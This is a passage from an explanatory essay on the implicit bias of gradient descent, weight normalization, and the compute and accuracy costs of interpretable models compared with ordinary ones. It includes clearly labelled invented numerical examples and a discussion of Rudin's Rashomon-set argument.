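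| Two equal factors, both starting at 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Two equal factors, both starting at 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

With equal factors, each weight grows in proportion to its current size. The gradient for w1 is always twice that for w2, so w1 grows by a factor of 100 in the time w2 grows by a factor of 10. If both start small, w2 is still small when w1 is large enough to satisfy the equation. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because it comes from the training process, not from a term in the loss.

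In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a broad class of parametrizations, gradient flow on the new parameters is equivalent to mirror descent on the original ones. Mirror descent measures distances between weights differently from ordinary gradient descent. *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (2020) states that its own equivalence theorem holds only in continuous time, not for the finite steps of real training.

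Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, calculate how quickly the error falls as the starting weights shrink. The error falls in proportion to the starting size with three or more factors, but more slowly with two, at a rate that depends on the data. In the example above, it falls with the square root of the starting size, so making the starting weights 100 times smaller reduces the error by only a factor of 10. In their experiments with noise, the error fell much more slowly with two factors, which suggests an advantage for deeper factorizations.

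Small starts also make training slow, as the table of times showed. Weight normalization, which dates from 2016, can reduce this conflict. It writes a list of weights as a length r times a direction:

x = r · u/‖u‖

and trains r and u separately. Chou, Rauhut and Ward (2023), in *Robust Implicit Regularization via Weight Normalization*, apply it to the factors of a linear model and show that the preference for sparse solutions survives much larger starts. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) summarizes the result as dividing the effective starting size by a number ρ, which is

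ρ = (r₀/m) · exp((m² − r₀²)/(2η))

Here r₀ is the starting length, m is a target length calculated from the data, and η is the learning rate for the length divided by the learning rate for the direction. With r₀ = 0.5, m = 1 and η = 0.1, ρ is about 21. In one experiment by Chou and colleagues, weight normalization reduced the error by a factor of more than 100,000. A smaller η strengthens the effect, but the calculation becomes numerically unstable if η is too small.

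Without the factors, weight normalization favours solutions with a small sum of squares, which needn't be sparse. In a two-weight example from *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (2019), the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 0). Gradient flow ends at (1, 1), and weight normalization at about (1, 0.61) if the length r starts near zero, so the preference is weak here. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026) analyses variants that replace r with a power or an exponential, and derives the bias separately for different powers.

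Weight normalization can also speed up training. *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the technique makes the error fall exponentially when a model with more parameters than necessary reconstructs a matrix from indirect measurements.

Most of these theorems are about linear models or matrix problems, so they don't predict the behaviour of a language model. But they show that a re-parametrized model needs its own starting values, learning rate and optimizer. If researchers reuse the settings of an ordinary network, they may blame the new parametrization for worse results that poor tuning caused.

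### Matching rules

Even well-tuned models can rank differently depending on what a comparison holds equal. All the numbers here are invented:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 10 million | 1 | 3.00 | 60% |
| Ordinary, large | 40 million | 4 | 2.80 | 66% |
| Readable | 10 million | 4 | 2.90 | 67% |

The readable model has a lower loss than the small ordinary model, which has the same number of parameters. Compared with the large ordinary model, which uses the same amount of compute, it has a higher loss but slightly better accuracy. If an ordinary model reaches a loss of 2.90 with 2 units of compute, the readable model needs 4 units to match it.

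It makes sense to compare models with equal parameters when memory is scarce, and with equal compute when the training budget is fixed. Users care most about accuracy on the intended task, but models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in loss. PRISM, for example, nearly matched ordinary language models on benchmarks but needed far more text to match their perplexity on one dataset. Parameter counts can also be ambiguous, because a two-factor network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one during training but the same number once the factors are multiplied together.

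Kolb and colleagues' results contain a real reversal. For each method, they looked for the sparsest network whose accuracy was within 5 or 10 percentage points of the original's. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the VGG-19 network gave these results:

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Compression, two factors | Compression, three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 484× | 440× |
| 10 points | 939× | 1,014× |

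Two factors work better than three under the stricter limit, but three work better under the looser one. Papers that each reported only one of the two rows could therefore make opposite recommendations.

### A constant gap in loss

A constant gap in loss can take different amounts of compute to close. In another invented example, an ordinary model's loss is 2 nats plus an excess that is 1.6 nats at one unit of compute and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. A readable model's loss is always 0.05 nats higher at the same compute.

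| Compute for the ordinary model | Its loss | Compute the readable model needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 1.1 times as much |
| 100 | 2.40 | 1.6 times as much |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.6 times as much |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 10 times as much |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | no amount is enough |

As the loss curve flattens, each further reduction of 0.05 nats takes more compute than the last, so the compute multiple grows. If Steerling-8B's concept module adds a constant amount to the loss, as Guide Labs claims in its June summary, the extra compute needed to offset it grows with scale.

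A shrinking gap can be equally misleading, because the gap in loss can shrink without the readable model becoming more efficient. If another readable model always needs ten times the compute of an ordinary one to reach the same loss, then on the same curve its loss is 0.4 nats higher at 100 units of compute but only 0.1 higher at 10,000. The figure of 100 to 1,000 times for sparse transformers is also a compute multiple, so it isn't directly comparable with a gap in nats.

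### Many equally good models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that the costs are often avoidable. She observes that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand. Researchers call such a set a Rashomon set, because Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

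The conclusion requires more than a large set of good models. For example, infinitely many neural networks compute XOR perfectly, but no linear model does. The readable class must also be flexible enough to approximate some of the good models, its inputs must mean something to people, and someone must be able to find the readable model. These requirements correspond to the three sources of cost.

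Data tables with meaningful columns often meet these conditions. Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, using only age, sex and number of prior offences. It has three short rules, one of which predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. The neural additive models described earlier also matched the accuracy of deep networks on some tables, though not on house prices.

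Noise may explain why simple models do well on such data. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisier outcomes tend to make the Rashomon set a larger share of all the models in a class. Whether someone is arrested again depends on many events that are missing from the data, so a complex model can learn little more than a simple one. Labels for clear photographs are much less noisy.

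Images also fail the requirement for meaningful inputs, because their inputs are single pixels. Rudin's answer is to build readable networks for images. *This Looks Like That*, which she co-authored, describes a prototype network that lost little accuracy on birds. But its prototypes can be hard to interpret, and concept bottlenecks have lost more accuracy on other image tasks. This evidence supports a modest loss of accuracy on some image tasks, but it doesn't show that readable networks generally avoid a loss.

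It is unclear what "equally good" means for language models. A gap of only 0.05 nats corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute at the flat end of the invented curve. Language models also have to perform well on a vast range of texts, so a readable model could match an ordinary model's average loss and still be much worse at rare but important tasks.

A good readable model may also be hard to find even when one exists. Finding the best small decision tree is NP-hard, although specialized software can solve many practical cases. In Kolb and colleagues' clothing experiment, SGD with a direct penalty likewise failed to find sparser neural networks within the model's function class. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more computation and expert time to build, and argues that high-stakes decisions justify both. Her argument is plausible for a bail decision based on a few columns of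 data, but much harder to accept for a general-purpose language model if training costs 100 times as much.
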